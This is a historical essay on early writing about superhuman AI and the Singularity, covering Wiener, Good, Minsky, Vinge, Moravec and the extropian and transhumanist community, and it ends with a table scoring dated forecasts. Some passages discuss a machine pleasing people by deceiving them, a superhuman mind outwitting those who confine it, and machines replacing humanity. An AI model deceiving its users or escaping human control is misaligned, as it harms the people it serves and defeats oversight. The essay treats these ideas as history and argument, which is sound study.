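More's case against the second step was stronger. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and would have to wait for experiments. Companies had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress accelerating by historical standards but never becoming vertical.

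Vinge did not really answer the first objection. He remarked that most people he met found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them, and he used his reply to imagine how the whole project might fail. He proposed Murphy's Counterpoint there, under which software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. This rule is enough to prevent infinite growth in Yudkowsky's scenario. If the speed of research depends on the quality of the software, and each doubling of the hardware still takes the same amount of research, the software improves exponentially and the hardware grows even faster, but neither becomes infinite on any date. Murphy's Counterpoint is therefore a good objection to the strongest form of the runaway, though Vinge did not draw this conclusion.

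He also suggested watching how engineers built very large systems. If they kept using deterministic rules, he would bet on failure. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, and the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years were best described as animals, the Singularity was probably on its way.

Vinge repeated his analogy with evolution when discussing the speed of the change. He wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, but he did not expect it. On the mailing list that September, he volunteered odds for different outcomes. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff through networks of many small cooperating processes. He thought the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage such complex software.

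Hanson wanted an argument for the first of these and did not get one. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) quoted Yudkowsky, who thought Vinge was right but agreed that a debate needed a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge. On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his dramatic opinions about their speed. The complaint about speed was fair, because Vinge had offered an analogy, which does not give an exponent for growth.

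Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, doubted that computing power was the right quantity to watch. He recalled that people had once plotted the population explosion, and when population growth slowed they plotted energy use, then expansion into space, and finally the speed and memory of computers. Each time, history seemed to have been leading up to the curve that was about to peak. He had once worked out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people fall into this habit, but thought computing deserved special attention because, unlike population and energy use, it had a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence, which could itself do research. This is the best reason anyone in the discussion gave for treating computing differently, although it depends on software rather than on growth in speed and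 memory.

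## What did these writers expect to become of humanity?

Hanson, Vinge and More disagreed about how fast the world would change, but speed alone doesn't determine whether change turns out well for people. Wiener, Good and Minsky thought the outcome depended on the goals people gave the machines. Drexler thought people could keep the machines confined. Moravec was content for machines to take humanity's place, while Vinge hoped people would become the superhuman minds themselves.

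### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an article for The New York Times, which never printed it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that Wiener used old tales of genies to warn that machines would do what people asked, even when they should have asked for something else.

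Wiener (1960) developed the warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which began as a lecture in December 1959 and appeared in *Science* the following May. He attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so people can always step in and correct it. His counterexample was a draughts program at IBM. It gave numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it.

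Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but they might understand it too late. He argued that being able to stop a machine is useless to people who don't know when to stop it, just as working muscles don't keep patients with ataxia from falling over when their nerves don't tell them where their legs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war would have to practise on war games, because humanity would not survive enough real wars to teach it. If the game's scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast to correct had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire,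 "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the draughts program, replied in Science that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that believing otherwise meant believing in magic or denying that people have free will.

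Samuel was right that his program had no will, but most of Wiener's examples don't require one. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following its instructions exactly. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" could cause the same trouble, because a machine whose task is to win must choose steps towards winning that its programmer may not have foreseen. Even if everything a program does follows from its instructions and data, its programmer may not know what it will do, just as a person can write axioms without knowing all the theorems that follow from them.

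Samuel's reply works better against another of Wiener's arguments. Wiener wrote that slave-owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Clever Greek slaves, he thought, must often have dominated their Roman masters. But those slaves had wishes of their own before they were enslaved, and the comparison assumes that a machine would have them too.

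*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) gives a fuller account of Samuel's position, which he explained to a journalist from Fortune. He expected programs that would change their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he insisted that people would first have to show them how, which would take more understanding than the machines had, so people would stay on top. His own program counts against this, because he had given it a method of learning but not the results, and it now beat him consistently. He attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This supports Wiener, since someone who needs years to follow an analysis can't check it before the machine acts.

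Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought anyone's chance of building a reasonable copy was about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But he also gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices. The exception matters because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a trained network of this general kind.

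Samuel had not changed his mind twenty years later. Commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained that people who shared it were blaming computers for human failings. Wiener had written in the 1952 paper that the dangers of machines were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel thought this was still true. The two men were closer than they sounded, because Wiener's concern in 1960 also involved a human failing. He worried that people could choose the wrong purpose for a fast machine, which could then do great damage before anyone noticed.

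### Knowing what to ask for

In his 1958 lecture, Good wanted machines to aim to serve human beings. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) had already imagined how such an aim might go wrong. As *AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises the story, its robots must serve and obey people and guard them from harm, so they interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

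Twelve years after the lecture, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) called for an association to study the machine, which he expected to see within a few decades. He argued that even if the chance of having it soon was small, its effects would be so large, "good or bad", that it was not too early to begin. He now gave weight to the bad outcomes, which he had left out of his 1965 calculation of the machine's value. He doubted that people could count on switching off a machine cleverer than they were, and concluded that they must keep an eye on its "motivation", as they should with politicians.

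In 1982 Good suggested how a machine might acquire suitable motives. People would give it many examples of behaviour that others had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics. The machine would work out one or more consistent general theories from these, detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations. This partly avoids Wiener's problem, because nobody has to write the purpose down.

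But the same examples can fit several theories. Suppose everyone who receives help in the examples is also pleased. The examples fit both "help people" and "please people", but the two rules lead to different actions once a machine is clever enough to please people by deceiving them. The examples also record what people called ethical, so a machine that learned from a slave-owning society might learn to approve of slavery. And a machine that could predict ethical judgments perfectly would not necessarily act on them.

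Good also considered building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the problems of ethics, since philosophers had not solved them in 2,500 years. This idea has the same weakness as his 1965 hope that the machine would tell people how to control it, because people would have to trust the machine before they had its answer.

Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, predicted that people would stop writing detailed programs and instead express their intentions through gestures and examples, while other programs wrote the code. He doubted that people know what they want. He also warned that anyone who lets a servant choose the means may find out too late that the servant misunderstood the goal, and that this danger grows with the range of methods the servant can use.

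Minsky also warned that people deceive themselves about their wishes. They tell themselves that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly, which assumes that the mind contains a single self with definite wishes. Minsky thought there was no such self. In the earlier version of the text he wrote that people "simply aren't made that way", and when he revised it for the web he added, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous."

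Minsky saw the greatest risk in programs that keep increasing their own powers. He thought people would want to build them partly to gain power and partly to avoid working out their own desires. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie would first wish to know what to wish for. He warned that with machines that powerful, the slightest careless mistake in design could put the machines' goals ahead of people's. Wiener had also warned, in a passage from *God and Golem, Inc.* used as an epigraph in Nemenyi (2023), that the future would not be a "comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on people.

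If Minsky was right that people have no single settled purpose, nobody can fully follow Wiener's advice to check the machine's purpose against the one people really desire. The examples for Good's machine would be ambiguous in the same way. But people can reject a bad result without a complete list of their wishes, just as a man who can't describe the house he wants can still turn down one without windows. This works as long as people can see the results and change their minds, and Wiener feared that fast machines would not leave them time for that.

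### Could people keep the machines confined?

Drexler, the engineer who wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986), also expected superhuman machines in the near future. According to Vinge, he argued that people could confine them, then examine their results and use them safely. If so, the machines' goals would matter less, because people would decide which ideas to use. Vinge considered confinement inherently impractical, since he expected a much faster mind to eventually outwit the people confining it.

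Even if confinement works, it also limits what the machine can be used for. People can check a mathematical proof line by line, even one that might have taken a genius to find, but they can't check a plan for the whole economy that way. They would have to trust the machine or try the plan. Governments would want its help with such plans most of all, as Cade had argued in 1966 when he described the pressure to let machines decide national policy.

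Vinge also rejected building rules into the machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. This argument is too general. A rule that prevents a machine from harming its owner makes it more valuable to the owner, just as brakes make a car more valuable. The argument is more convincing for rules that protect everyone else, because the owner then loses some of the machine's ability while other people get the benefit.

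### Machines as heirs

Moravec did not expect people to stay in charge. He wrote in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines threaten human existence, because machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. But he regarded these machines as humanity's children, which would carry its culture forward. He proposed uploading for people who wanted to join them. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain layer by layer with a program that behaves the same way, while the patient stays awake to confirm that nothing has changed.

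Others in the field took humanity's replacement for granted. *Just Another Artifact*, a critical paper from 1998, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of a meeting that Minsky and Moravec attended. The group began discussing a future in which machines would make all the critical decisions and inevitably decide that humanity was not worth supporting. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that this might not happen, he was called "conservative".

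The comparison with children assumes that the machines would inherit something people value. Good questioned this in 1970. If machines replaced people but were not conscious, he wrote, their society might continue in complex and interesting ways with nobody there to be interested. He called this a "zombie world" and gave it a value of zero. He still thought it better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he gave those societies a negative value. But a zombie world should be compared with the future people would otherwise have, not with the worst of their past, and it would be a loss if that future were worth living in.

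Moravec also argued for building the machines quickly, in a passage from *Mind Children* that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He wrote that every culture will sooner or later face something that could destroy it, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid, the expansion of the sun or an invasion from the stars. A larger, more diverse and more competent culture can cope with larger dangers, which come less often. A culture that grows fast enough therefore has some chance of surviving forever, while one that holds back from intelligent machines does not remain viable.

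A culture has a chance of lasting forever only if the danger of its destruction falls fast enough. If the danger stays at 0.1 per cent per century, the culture has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years and no chance of lasting forever. If growth halves the danger every century, the dangers of all future centuries add up to only 0.2 per cent, so the culture has a 99.8 per cent chance of lasting forever. But if the danger falls more slowly, to a half of its first value in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the sum grows without limit and destruction is still certain eventually.

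Moravec was therefore right that a culture has to keep reducing its dangers, and quickly, to have any chance of lasting forever. But this doesn't justify haste if the machines are themselves a danger. Suppose that building them now carries a 10 per cent risk of destroying the culture, and that success would remove every other danger. Waiting a century adds a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction, so waiting is better if the extra time lowers the risk from the machines even slightly, to 9.9 per cent or less.

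Haste makes more sense if another danger is large and near. If nuclear war, for example, had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the culture every century, waiting a hundred years would remove as much risk as it added only if it made the machines completely safe. Good was in such a situation when he wrote, during the Cold War, that human survival depended on building the machine early. Most of Moravec's examples are much rarer or more distant. Several also call for particular tools, such as telescopes and vaccines, which people might develop without building machines that can replace humans.

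Moravec could reply that the culture survives as long as machines carry it on, even if people die out. That would strengthen his case for haste, because the machines would no longer threaten what he wants to preserve. But the argument would persuade only people who already accept the machines as their heirs. Wiener had rejected the general case for haste in 1960, when he wrote that valuing knowledge doesn't justify assuming that the faster people use their new powers, the better.

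### Becoming one's own successor

Vinge was much less comfortable with the idea of replacement. He thought human extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. A world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, for instance as parts of machines or of larger minds. Some might be very humanlike, but so single-mindedly devoted to their work that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. These minds might be the closest thing left to human beings. Vinge wrote that, despite his optimism about technology, he would have been more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

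Vinge's best hope was that people would become "their own successors", perhaps through intelligence amplification. Their knowledge of their roots would then temper any injustice that followed, and they could live as long as the universe allowed. If the new minds grew out of people, Wiener's problem of giving a purpose to something foreign would also be reduced, because they would start with human purposes, along with all the confusion Minsky had described.

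But Vinge doubted that the person would survive. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a repeating loop of tape than a person. To go on living, it has to grow. Once it had grown great enough, it would be everything the original was but vastly more, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with "the soul that it was originally".

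A mind of fixed size could avoid the loop by discarding old memories to make room for new ones. But eventually none of the memories the person started with would remain, so forgetting threatens the original person as much as growth does.

Minsky had raised a related question, asking whether copies of people in machines would be genuine extensions of the originals or new "person-things" that merely resemble them. Moravec's surgeon seems to offer an answer, because the patient changes gradually and notices no break. Vinge's doubt is harder to remove, since it would remain even if every step preserved the person. A child becomes an adult through such steps, and most people regard the two as the same person even though the adult remembers little of early childhood. Anyone who thinks continuity is enough can accept Vinge's future as survival, but someone who also wants the later mind to care about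 the same things can't be sure it will, because each small change in its concerns can lead to another.

Becoming one's own successor also helps only those who change. Vinge hoped that people who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". Since they would not really be masters, their future would depend on the wishes of those who had changed.

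## How did readers of these texts become a community?

Moravec's idea of uploading and Vinge's hope that people would become their own successors appealed most to readers who wanted to be alive when these things happened. In the 1970s and 1980s, people like this tended to join small organisations devoted to a single subject, such as cryonics, life extension or space colonies. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) reports that these groups were often isolated from one another and lacked a shared worldview. By 2000, many of the people interested in these subjects had read the same books and spent years arguing on the same mailing list.

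Bostrom took part in these events from 1995 and co-founded one of the organisations he describes, so his history is partly a memoir. Some of it can be checked against magazines, archived messages and a newspaper report from the time.

### Cryonics, space colonies and hypertext

Cryonics means freezing people who have just died, in the hope that future doctors can repair and revive them. Robert Ettinger proposed it in a 1962 book, but few people signed up, and two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Alcor, founded in 1972, and the Cryonics Institute, founded in 1976, lasted longer.

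Ettinger had left the repair of freezing damage to future medicine. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* gave cryonicists a more definite idea of how that repair might work. He expected nanotechnology to produce machines small enough to enter and repair cells. The editors of Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics* (1986), called it the cryonics book of the decade and thought it extremely likely to bring in a large new wave of people. They urged members to buy copies for friends, libraries and newspaper reviewers, and offered autographed copies for $17.95. Cryonicists who bought the book for its repair machines also found a forecast of superhuman artificial intelligence in it.

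Drexler had worked on plans for space colonies as a student. In 1986 he and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute, an organization his readers could join. Its purpose was to prepare the world for nanotechnology and promote its safe use.

Some people belonged to several of these groups. Keith Henson, for example, had helped found the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space. By April 1991 he was writing a column on future technology for *Cryonics*. That month's issue also contained a column on "immortalist philosophy" by Max More, who had already co-founded another magazine. It also reviewed *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), Ed Regis's humorous book about people like them.

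Robin Hanson met several of these groups at once. He moved to California in 1984 with degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, and worked on artificial intelligence for the aerospace company Lockheed and for NASA. In California he got to know the people around Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide library of linked documents. He also met Drexler, who showed him an early draft of *Engines of Creation*. This circle discussed artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and cryonics as well as hypertext. In 1991, Hanson and many of the Xanadu people joined the extropians' new mailing list.

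Drexler also wrote with Mark Miller of Xanadu about "agoric computing", which *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* explains. Computers usually share out processor time and disk space by simple rules, such as first come, first served, and a few careless users can fill a disk. Miller and Drexler wanted programs to trade these resources with one another instead. The FAQ compares existing systems to centrally planned economies, which its contributors thought worked only on a small scale. The extropians applied this preference for markets much more widely.

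### The magazine and its politics

More and T. O. Morrow, the pen name of Tom Bell, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. More had grown up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meaning growth in things such as intelligence, information and vitality. In a recollection published by Roots of Progress, More described the founders as two graduate students with no money.

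*Extropy* probably had a very small circulation at first. *The Subculture*, a later account of the movement, gives the first print run as fifty copies. That figure may be unreliable, because the same account lists the physicist Richard Feynman as a subscriber, and he died in February 1988, before the first issue appeared.

Reboil's *Extropy* lists the contents of the 17 issues the magazine had published by 1996. The second issue includes More's review of *Mind Children* and an article that Henson wrote with Arel Lucas. Moravec later wrote two articles for the magazine, as did Benford, so people who had read their books now shared a magazine with them. Neural's *Extropy n.2* gives the contents of a 47-page issue from 1993. That issue has an editorial by More, Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace", Hal Finney on electronic cash, J. Storrs Hall on tiny computers and the first part of an interview with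 Miller.

The founders also set up the Extropy Institute. Vita-More (2006) dates this to 1990 in *ANNOUNCE*, the statement that closed the institute, while Bostrom gives 1992. The institute may have begun informally before it became a legal organisation, which would explain both dates.

The best figures for the Extropy Institute's size come from *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, which reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the mailing list. The institute's office was an upstairs room in More's apartment, and More admitted that it was just scraping by. In 1997, full membership cost $95 a year and student membership $30, according to the institute's *New Mission Statement and Information*. Even if all 360 members had paid the full price, they would have brought in only about $34,000 a year.

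The institute held its first conference on 30 April and 1 May 1994, at a hotel in Sunnyvale, California. Whitaker's *PARTY* (1994) invited extropians to a party the night before at his shared house in nearby Cupertino. He also sent the invitation to the cypherpunks, a group that promoted encryption to protect privacy. Four more conferences followed, including one on biotechnology in 1999. Some extropians also lived together. McClellan interviewed Romana Machado, an Apple employee who had just set up house in Sunnyvale with two other extropians to "increase each other's productivity".

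More summed up the philosophy in five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The initials spell "Best do it so". Spontaneous order, an idea that free-market economists used, is order that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone planning it. More applied this idea to pollution, telling McClellan that people polluted the air and oceans because nobody owned them, and that private owners would use them more sensibly.

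The FAQ recommends ten books, including *Engines of Creation*, *Mind Children* and *Great Mambo Chicken*. At least three of the others, among them Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, argue for free markets or celebrate them. The list includes nothing by Good or Vinge, although the FAQ has an entry on the Singularity and credits Vinge with popularizing it. The Singularity was therefore one of many interests for this community, which had formed as much around nanotechnology, cryonics and politics as around machines that design better machines.

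Subscribers argued about whether an extropian had to be a libertarian. In October 1997 one of them asked whether someone could be an extropian and still think that only a worldwide dictatorship could prevent a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on Earth. The same writer had the impression that subscribers who challenged libertarianism on the list were scolded. If a single accident could kill everyone, leaving people to make their own choices might not be safe enough, and a group that made spontaneous order a principle had a reason to avoid that conclusion. Max More later replaced the principle with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control but commits its supporters to fewer economic views.

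### What the mailing list added

Perry Metzger started the extropians' mailing list in 1991 and soon handed it over to others. *Extropy* published only 17 issues in about eight years, so its readers usually waited several months to see a reply to an article, but subscribers to the list could answer the same day. When Hanson collected comments on Vinge's Singularity in 1998, the open discussion that Finney and colleagues held on the list took days.

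The same people also kept meeting on the extropians mailing list. Bostrom names Finney, Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Alexander Chislenko among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s, and all four commented on Vinge's or Moravec's ideas in 1998. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a searchable archive, originally covered about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over some eight years, or about 45 messages a day and an average of 65 per author. People who had argued so often knew one another's positions and could return to weak points. Hanson's criticism of Yudkowsky's doubling series, for example, led Yudkowsky to admit that he had not meant the series as a technical argument.

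Speed also had drawbacks. In August 1996 Eugene Leitl complained that technical discussion was at times completely absent. More (1996), in *Extropians list archives*, answered that the subject changed from physics or neuroscience to philosophy and back. Bostrom wrote that the quality of the messages varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. He was a participant and gave no examples, but the 1998 discussion supports him on at least one subject. In it, Hanson, Finney and More examined the speed of a takeoff more critically than Good or Vinge had in print.

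The extropians also developed a shared vocabulary. The FAQ explains why they said "uploading", although earlier writers had also said "downloading". People upload a file to a larger machine and download it to a smaller one, and extropians expected the new hardware to be better than the brain. Other terms showed their opinions more openly. They called death "de-animation", which suggests that it might be reversible, and McClellan heard them call the bad news in ordinary broadcasts "disasturbation". Such terms saved time among people who agreed, but they also made it easier to take doubtful claims for granted and made the group look more like a sect to outsiders.

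Readers who used the word "Singularity" also didn't necessarily mean the same thing by it. The FAQ gives two definitions. In the first, population and technology speed each other up until physical limits slow them down, and the Singularity is the moment when progress is fastest. The second is Vinge's horizon of prediction. The moment of fastest progress has a fixed date, and people might understand it perfectly well, whereas Vinge's horizon would move forward with the observer. The FAQ nevertheless gives about 2035 as the most common guess, without saying which event the date refers to.

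### How people found their way in

McClellan met Regina Pancake, who made props for science-fiction films and television. She had signed up for cryonics after a car crash, and this led her to the extropians in about 1991. He wrote that many members had also come through cryonics, though he gave no numbers. This fits the hopes of Alcor's editors in 1986.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, found these ideas through books. At eleven he read Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken*. Regis made fun of people who built rockets in their backyards and of scientists with extravagant ideas, but he also explained those ideas, and the book introduced Yudkowsky to artificial intelligence and nanotechnology as real possibilities. Later he read the page in *True Names and Other Dangers* where Vinge described falling "over an abyss" as he tried to extrapolate technology. Yudkowsky recalled thinking "Yep. He's right"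 and knowing at once that he would spend the rest of his life on this.

He told this story years later, after he had made the subject his career, and people often remember such moments as more sudden than they were. But the story fits what he did in the 1990s. He posted heavily on the extropians' list as a teenager in the middle of the decade, and he published *Staring into the Singularity* at 17. By 1999 he described himself in his message signature as voting for Libertarians and heading for the Singularity.

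Nick Bostrom entered the community through the list, which he joined in 1995. As a student in Sweden he was already interested in improving human mental abilities, and on the list he learned about cryonics, uploading and artificial intelligence. By his account, many people first encountered transhumanist views there in those years. They could read the list wherever they had e-mail, whereas Hanson had needed to move to California to meet the Xanadu circle.

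The details of how Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom joined survive because all three became well known. Their cases are therefore poor evidence about the typical subscriber, who may have read the messages for a few months and left. But they do show that people came to the same discussion through different texts: a draft of *Engines of Creation*, a humorous book of reportage and a page by Vinge.

### The missing five years

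The extropians' list was private until the summer of 1996, so researchers have to rely on *Extropy* and people's memories for what the extropians said before then. More told Leitl that August that the list had no archive for its first five years and that a public one had opened only a couple of weeks before. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* dated the end of the private period to 1998, but a reader pointed out that the public archive contained messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser agreed that he had probably got the year wrong.

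The list was private partly so that people could speak without worrying that their employers would hear of it. By 1996, anyone who needed that protection could post through an anonymous remailer, a service that hides the sender's address. A subscriber named Tim Freeman pointed this out, and More, who agreed, gave it as one reason for opening the list.

Almost all of the early messages survived in More's files, mostly on floppy disks. Hanson proposed that one volunteer collect everyone's private files and permissions, then use a program to delete every message and quotation from people who had not agreed. Nobody seems to have finished the job. In June 1999 Yudkowsky heard that nobody had archived the first five years and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax and said that he still had practically everything. But in 2012 Muehlhauser thought it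 nearly impossible to get permission from everyone involved.

This gap covers the years when the community formed, including the months after Vinge's NASA paper and Bostrom's arrival. More has said that from the early 1990s subscribers discussed many ideas that people now consider prophetic. He may be right, but readers without access to the private files can't check who proposed an idea first, or whether it appeared on the list before a subscriber put it into print. They also can't tell how often people raised the dangers of superhuman machines in those years, or how others replied.

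### A more respectable transhumanism

The extropians' image became a problem for members who wanted academics to take their ideas seriously. Extropians greeted one another with "Upward and Outward!" and a handshake that ended with both arms in the air. Some took new names, such as Jay Prime Positive. McClellan's story appeared under a line describing them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". He made fun of them but noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

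In early 1998 Bostrom, by then at the London School of Economics, and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom wrote in *Announcement* (2 February 1998) that it aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". It would publish a journal, organise conferences and offer free membership. In his history he added that he had also wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political view, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier groups.

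The association promised in its mission statement to make the public aware of the risks of new technologies as well as their benefits. This was a change of emphasis from dynamic optimism, but the Foresight Institute had already been working on the safe use of nanotechnology since 1986.

The new association had two founding documents. In April Bostrom posted a link to the first, the *Transhumanist Declaration*, which states the basic principles. He wrote the second, a long set of questions and answers, and more than fifty people commented on drafts of it.

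More contributed ideas to that document, so the founding of the association was less of a break than it might look. The two groups also shared members and many beliefs. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) described extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism. The association's founders objected mainly to the extropians' politics and presentation. Bostrom's history is the main source for their motives, and as a founder he had an interest in making his association look more mature than its predecessor. But McClellan's article, published three years before the association was founded, shows that he did not invent the extropians' image problem.

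### An institute for the Singularity

Yudkowsky's work on machine intelligence grew partly out of a disagreement on the same list. He thought More, in his 1998 comments on Vinge, underestimated how different an artificial mind would be from a human one. In response he began a long document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, about a program that could improve itself and how to make it friendly to people.

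In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, a message dated 1 September, Yudkowsky (1999) asked how many people had started the Extropy and Foresight institutes, where the institutes had found money and volunteers, and when they had become legal nonprofits. He added that readers could guess why he was asking but shouldn't take it as a promise.

Sandberg replied the next day that the Swedish transhumanist association had begun as a mailing list and become a formal nonprofit in 1996. Volunteers did most of the work, which kept costs down but slowed progress, so members were setting up a separate company that could pay people to write and teach. The Extropy Institute had the same difficulty, since it had grown out of a magazine that More and Morrow started as students.

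In May 2000 Yudkowsky discussed starting a new organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a Foresight Institute gathering. That July he formed the Singularity Institute and began to work full time on the risks and opportunities of artificial intelligence. Thirty years earlier, Good had called for an association to study the ultraintelligent machine.

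## How do the dated forecasts stand at the end of 2026?

Most of the dates these writers gave for thinking machines have passed, as has von Foerster's date for infinite population, 13 November 2026. Scoring each forecast requires a test, but the writers seldom said what would count as success. The tests in the table use the forecaster's own terms where those are clear enough.

The earliest forecast in the table comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. He predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Muehlhauser, who traced old predictions to their sources.

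| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What counts as a hit | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | It beats the human champion in a match | Thirty years late |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | One machine helps with most kinds of mental work | More than thirty years late |
| 1962 | Good | Machines bring an explosive development in science | 1978 | Machines make science advance far faster than ever before | Missed |
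| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | A machine far surpasses everyone at all intellectual work | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | The same | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to Darrach | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | One machine can read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics | Missed |
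| 1978 | Moravec | A $1 million machine matches the brain | About 1988 | It reaches his estimate of the brain's computing power | Missed |
| 1985 | Solomonoff | Machine researchers reach an "infinity point" | About 2036 | The research community grows a hundredfold in about 11 years | Open |
| 1988 | Moravec | A $10 million supercomputer matches the brain | Before 2010 | 10^13 operations a second | Hit by 2003 |
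| 1988 | Moravec | A $1,000 computer matches the brain | 2030 | 10^13 operations a second | Hit by 2017, counting graphics chips |
| 1993 | Vinge | People can create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Someone builds it | Missed |
| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence arrives | 2005–2030 | A mind surpasses people in general, not only in some subjects | Open |
| 1998 | Moravec | Home computers match the brain | Before 2030 | 10^14 operations a second | Hit in 2025, counting graphics chips |
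| 1999 | Kurzweil | A personal computer matches the brain | About 2020 | 2 × 10^16 calculations a second | Missed |

The forecasts about hardware did much better than the forecasts about minds, though Good's first forecast was partly right. He thought it "odds on" that somebody would build the brain within a hundred years, and estimated that, if so, it would take 20 years, within a factor of one and a half (about 13 to 30 years). By the 2020s people had machines that were useful for most kinds of mental work, so he was right that it would happen within a century. But it took about 64 years, more than three times his central guess and more than twice the top of his range.

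His 1965 forecast is harder to hold against him, because "more probable than not" can mean a chance only slightly above 50 per cent. A forecaster who uses the phrase properly can still be wrong almost half the time.

It is doubtful that AI meets the forecast attributed to Minsky even now. Current models can discuss Shakespeare, but greasing a car requires a robot. On his blog Noahpinion in November 2026, the economist Noah Smith said only that robotics looks "conquerable" with the current type of AI.

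The table omits Simon's other famous forecast, from 1960, that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, and in some kinds of problem solving, so the forecast fell short of the human-level AI it seems to predict. The chess forecast had a different flaw. Some early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue won in 1997 without doing so, so even a correct date for chess would have been weak evidence about general intelligence.

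### Parity without a mind

Moravec has the best record in the table, apart from his 1978 forecast. Even in 1998, a thousand personal computers, at his figure of 500 MIPS each, had only about 1/200 of the computing power he then estimated for the brain. The forecasts in *Mind Children* came true early. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer for a little over $5 million that could do about 10^13 operations a second. By 2017, a $700 graphics card could do as many.

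Moravec's 1998 estimate was ten times higher. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card of about that speed for $2,000 (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money). Whether this fulfils his forecast depends on what counts as an operation. A graphics chip applies the same instruction to many numbers at once, which suits neural nets but makes it less flexible than the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind. An ordinary desktop processor is still several hundred times too slow. Home users still can't reach Kurzweil's higher figure, which is about six times the graphics card's speed even by Nvidia's most generous count.

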